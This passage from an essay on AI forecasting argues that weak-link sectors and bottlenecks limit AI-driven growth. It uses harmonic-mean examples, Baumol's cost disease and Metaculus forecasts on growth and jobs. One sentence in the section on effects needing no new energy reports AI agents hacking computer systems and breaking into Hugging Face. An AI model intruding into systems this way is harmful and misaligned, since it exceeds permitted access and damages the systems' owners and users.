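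The essay also counts much less against the AI-first view than its title suggests. AI that automates desk research doesn't need robots, and a laboratory would pay more than $25 an hour for a brilliant scientist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that superhuman but expensive AGI would not meet their definition. Their 0.4 percent forecast is for cheap AI that does nearly all work, including physical work, and it leaves open whether AI will transform research first.

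### Weak links in the economy

Growth forecasts have the same structure, because an economy needs many things at once. In Jones's model of a single research field, slow tasks hold back fast ones and so limit the field's progress. Jones adds that such bottlenecks are probably nested, with slow fields in turn limiting the progress of the whole economy.

Take three equally important sectors, say software, medicine and construction, and suppose AI makes them 100, 4 and 2 times as productive. The simple average is 35. If people need all three and can't easily replace one with another, the harmonic mean is a better guide:

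3 ÷ (1/100 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 3.9

Making software infinitely productive would raise this only to 4, while making construction 4 times as productive instead of twice would raise it to 5.9. Economists call sectors like construction here weak links, because improving them helps the whole the most.

The economy gains even less when a sector has a bottleneck of its own. Suppose AI does all the thinking in medicine instantly, but thinking was only half the work, so medicine becomes twice as productive. If software is again 100 times as productive and construction doesn't improve, the economy becomes only about twice as productive.

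Jones bases this partly on "Baumol's cost disease", named after the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Industries that improve slowly then account for more of the economy and have more influence on its growth. Farming and manufacturing have both shrunk as a share of the economy in rich countries, largely because they became so productive.

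Jones thinks health works similarly, because a person depends on many organs and the failure of any one can be fatal. A cure for cancer would still leave people at risk of heart disease, strokes and dementia, so living much longer would require progress against most of these diseases. This is another reason to doubt the 65 percent forecast for life extension, unless researchers find a way to slow ageing, which would delay many diseases at once.

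One reply is that people and money can move between industries. If software became 100 times as productive, it would need far fewer workers, and the rest could go into medicine and construction. In the example, the best arrangement leaves about 8 percent of workers in software and puts 54 percent in construction. The economy then becomes 5.3 times as productive instead of 3.9, which is a third better but still far below 35. People might also change what they buy, and if they were happy with more software and fewer houses, the weak links would matter less.

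The stronger reply is that automation may reach the slow sectors. If robots made both medicine and construction 20 times as productive, the harmonic mean would rise to 27. Jones's own model supports this, because in it AI overcomes a bottleneck by taking over more of the tasks. An industrial explosion would improve the sectors that hold the others back, so people who expect one can accept Jones's argument about weak links and still predict very fast growth.

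The chance of explosive growth depends heavily on whether sectors speed up together. Suppose energy, medicine and construction each have a 50 percent chance of a large speed-up, and growth explodes only if all three get one. If the chances are independent, the probability of explosive growth is 12.5 percent. If one thing, such as a good general-purpose robot, determines whether all three speed up, the probability is 50 percent. A forecaster who treats the sectors as separate problems will underestimate the chance of explosive growth, and probably also the chance of hardly any growth.

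The 35 forecasters who answered Metaculus's growth question seem to expect weak links to limit growth. Growth of 7.4 percent a year would double the world economy in just under ten years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect doublings every year or two. Together, the Metaculus forecasters put a 75 percent chance on growth below 11.6 percent, a rate that would double the economy about every six years.

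### Effects that need no new energy or medicine

Many of AI's effects don't depend on a breakthrough in energy or biotechnology. The median expert on the institute's panel expects AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, and 15 percent of adults to use it daily for companionship or emotional support, up from 6 percent. AI also doesn't need such a breakthrough to write mathematical proofs and software, make forecasts, or hack computer systems, as AI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. All of these uses need electricity, but existing kinds of power station can supply it.

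Job loss could be the largest such effect. The median forecast from 28 Metaculus forecasters is that about 40 percent of working-age Americans will have a job five years after AGI, compared with about 60 percent now. This fall would not require a breakthrough in energy or biotechnology. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 18 to 56 percent, so the forecasters are very uncertain about its size.

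Experts seem to expect AI to have large effects even before AGI. In spring 2026, they gave a 70 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity or another "technology of the century" by 2040, but only a little over a 20 percent chance that AGI would arrive by then.

These effects still take time to spread. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute), a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because a capability may exist well before companies have introduced it in each city and met each set of rules. But AI's effects can spread without waiting for a clinical trial or a new power plant. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the first commercial fusion plant in 2045, people will live with AI's effects on work, software and politics for 15 years before they can buy electricity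 from fusion.
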